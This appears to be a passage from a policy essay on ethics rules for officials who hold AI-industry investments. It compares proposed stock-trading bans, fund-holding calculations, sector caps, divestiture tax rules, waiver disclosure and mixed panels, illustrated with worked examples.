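The Restore Trust in Congress Act, introduced in the House in September 2025 by Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, would make members, their spouses and their dependent children sell individual shares. The HONEST Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would also ban owning them. A Senate committee approved it by one vote in July 2025, in a version that extended the ban to future presidents and vice presidents. The Stop Insider Trading Act, from Representative Bryan Steil, would stop members from buying listed shares but let them keep those they already own, as long as they give notice before selling. The House Administration Committee approved it in January 2026.

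By then a version had passed committee in each chamber, but neither had become law. In August, Senator Warren and Representative Garcia were still writing about a ban on presidents owning individual shares as something for Congress to consider. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

All three bills would let members own funds. The Magaziner-Roy and Hawley bills allow diversified funds, so whether they address sector-wide stakes depends on how "diversified" is defined. If Congress adopted the executive branch's definition, Official B could move the money into a technology fund. Under Steil's bill, B could keep the shares. The bans mainly target insider trading and favors to single companies, and they would be more effective against those.

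### Counting what a fund owns

The most direct fix would be to count the AI shares inside each fund. The nuclear regulator's 25% test is a simple version of this. But applying the current $50,000 limit for industry-wide rules to shares held inside funds would go much too far, because an official with about $103,000 in an S&P 500 fund would already be over the limit.

It would be better to count only the AI holdings beyond those of a typical investor:

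excess = AI shares − (AI's share of the market × all shares owned)

If AI makes up 39% of the US market, the rough figure used earlier, someone with $1 million in a total-market fund holds $390,000 of AI shares and has no excess. Moving $100,000 of that money into an AI fund raises the AI shares to $451,000 and the excess to $61,000. Official B, who holds $300,000 of AI shares and nothing else, has an excess of $183,000. A $50,000 limit on the excess would stop Official B and the person who moved the money from working on an AI rule, but not someone who kept the full $1 million in the total-market fund.

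This measure still excuses large gains. Under the earlier electricity policy, which raises AI shares by 10% and lowers the rest by 2%, the person with $1 million in the total-market fund gains $26,800, nearly as much as B's $30,000. The justification would be the general one for excusing shared interests, that millions of savers gain at the same rate. Ethics offices would also need to know every fund's holdings, which private funds may refuse to disclose, as Warsh's did. Agencies could treat any fund with secret holdings as if it were invested entirely in the official's field.

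### Capping the sector's share of an official's wealth

The second possibility is a cap, such as the 20% sector limit for diversified trusts. A looser example is the food and drug regulator's rule that lower-ranking employees must keep regulated holdings below half of their investments.

Official C has $300,000 in an S&P 500 fund, of which 48.7% is AI-related. To meet a 20% cap, C could keep at most about $123,000 in the fund and would have to move the other $177,000.

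| C's portfolio | AI share | Gain from the electricity policy |
|---|---|---|
| All in the S&P 500 fund | 48.7% | $11,500 |
| $123,000 in the fund, the rest in Treasury securities | 20% | $4,700 |
| $123,000 in the fund, the rest in non-AI shares | 20% | $1,200 |

Treasury securities reduce the gain less than non-AI shares, which fall when other businesses pay more for electricity and so give C a reason to care about that cost. Holding the shares is probably also cheaper for C. If shares return three percentage points a year more than Treasuries, C would give up about $5,300 a year by keeping $177,000 in Treasuries.

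A cap based only on a percentage of wealth would let the very rich hold far too much. Under a 20% cap, someone with $2 billion could hold $400 million in AI. The cap would also need a dollar limit, and the rules would have to specify whether a house or a pension counts as wealth.

### Selling more, and choosing what to buy

Governments could require more officials to sell their holdings. Canada's experience suggests that the administrative cost is small. In 2025-2026 its ethics commissioner issued 182 orders reimbursing officials for the costs of selling assets, running trusts or leaving outside activities. The reimbursements totaled about $1.7 million, or roughly $9,200 per order.

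That figure doesn't include the larger losses that some officials bear themselves. Ian Greene, a professor emeritus at York University, warned that big tax bills would discourage good candidates, and Conacher proposed a tax exemption. The United States already lets officials defer the tax through certificates of divestiture. Officials can also lose money on the sale itself. If the buyers of a $10 million stake in a private startup demand a 25% discount because the shares are hard to resell, the official loses $2.5 million.

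Stark suggested a compromise in which a trustee sells the assets and reinvests the money, and the official stays out of matters affecting each asset until it is sold. The trustee could then wait for a fair price. This would work for a few companies, but an official who had to stay out of matters affecting hundreds of AI startups could do little work on AI.

When officials sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest, the US government could defer their capital gains tax only if they reinvest outside the field they regulate. An AI regulator who sold AI shares would then lose the deferral if they put the proceeds into a technology fund. The rule would cost the Treasury no more than the present deferral, but officials would have fewer funds to choose from and might pay slightly higher fees.

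### Putting dollar values in waivers

David Sacks's crypto waiver described his remaining interest as less than 3.8% of his investment assets but did not give the total value of those assets. A published waiver could give the holding's value as a range, the amount the official would gain if the sector rose 10%, and any share of a fund's profits the official would receive later. Readers could then check whether the stake was small.

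For instance, a waiver might state that an official holds $50 million to $75 million in the sector and would therefore gain $5 million to $7.5 million if those holdings rose 10%. The agency could still grant the waiver, but it would have to explain publicly why a gain that large was unlikely to affect the official's judgment.

The main drawback would be less privacy for officials. Lori Turnbull, a professor at Dalhousie University, told Canada's ethics committee that demanding too much disclosure could deter people from public office. Publishing the value of a stake in one startup could also reveal what investors think the company is worth, though publishing ranges for a whole sector would largely avoid this. The committee asked only for the sector and type of assets in blind trusts, which would show that a minister had AI holdings but not whether they were worth $5,000 or $50 million.

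Disclosure does not remove an official's financial motive. Burgum disclosed his holdings, which allowed ProPublica to report on them, but he kept his venture funds. Including figures in a waiver is an easy improvement, but it works only if someone is willing to act on them.

### Panels with mixed interests

A government could also give the decision to several people with different holdings. Choosing people with stakes in different AI companies wouldn't be enough, as the president's technology council shows. The group would need to include people who lose when the AI industry gains.

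Even then, equal numbers on each side don't produce equal motives. Under the electricity policy, a member like B with $300,000 in AI gains $30,000, while a member with the same sum in other industries loses 2%, or $6,000. It would take five such members to match B's motive. Members with no stake either way would be more useful than a balance of interested ones, because they could decide the vote.

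Members could also trade favors. The AI investor might agree to protection for utilities in return for faster permits, leaving households to pay for both. The panel would need someone to represent people who own no shares. It would also be slower than a single official and harder to hold responsible. In the United States, Section 208 would disqualify members with large stakes from particular matters unless they got waivers, so a mixed panel is easier to set up to give advice than to make decisions.

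Canada's screen avoids a panel by passing the file to another minister, Dominic LeBlanc. That works when only the prime minister has the conflict. It is a less convincing guarantee of independence, since LeBlanc owes his post to Carney. Carney can also dismiss the screen's administrators, who are his chief of staff and the country's top civil servant.

### Recruitment and expertise

Critics of nearly every stricter rule object that capable people will refuse to serve. Michael Wernick, a former head of Canada's public service, warned that overly restrictive rules could keep out people from the private sector, but added that lax rules could attract the wrong people. Ariane Mignolet, Quebec's ethics commissioner, thinks the rules put everyone on an equal footing.

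Strict rules on assets seem to burden a fairly small group, judging by the Canadian figures. In March 2026, 1,334 officials were subject to the ban on controlled assets, and on average about 81 blind trusts were active each year. But it is unknown how many people turned down a job because of the ban, and they may include the most experienced candidates. The problem is worse in AI, where leading companies pay partly in shares that are hard to sell.

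An expert who won't sell their stake can still testify, answer an agency's questions or comment on a draft rule as an outsider. But the government loses their judgment when it makes the decision, which can matter a great deal on technical questions few people understand. For a temporary adviser on one narrow question, a waiver, with the stake's dollar value made public, may be better than going without the advice. The case for a waiver is weaker for an official who directs AI policy for years, because a sector-wide stake would affect far more decisions.

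### What counts as AI

A ban or a cap on AI holdings requires a list of AI companies. If the food and drug regulator's 10% test were applied to AI, Nvidia would clearly exceed the threshold, but whether Microsoft or Amazon did would depend on how accountants divide cloud revenue. Once a company crossed 10%, the test would treat all of it as AI, including its office software or warehouses. Many startups, by contrast, would call all of their revenue AI.

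Bianco's count of AI-related companies includes utilities. A ban on owning utility stocks would be excessive for an official who writes testing rules for chatbots, but appropriate for one who decides where data centers connect to the power grid.

Defining the sector by each office's work makes more sense than looking for one definition of AI. An office that licenses chip exports could list chipmakers, their main suppliers and their largest buyers. An office that tests frontier models could list the developers and the companies that own large parts of them. The nuclear regulator already publishes a list of this kind, which employees can check without working out any company's revenue.

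A list would still miss some companies and include others that barely gain, and each agency would have to update it as the industry changed. An official such as Sacks, whose job covered all of AI policy, would need a list so long that selling everything on it might be simpler.
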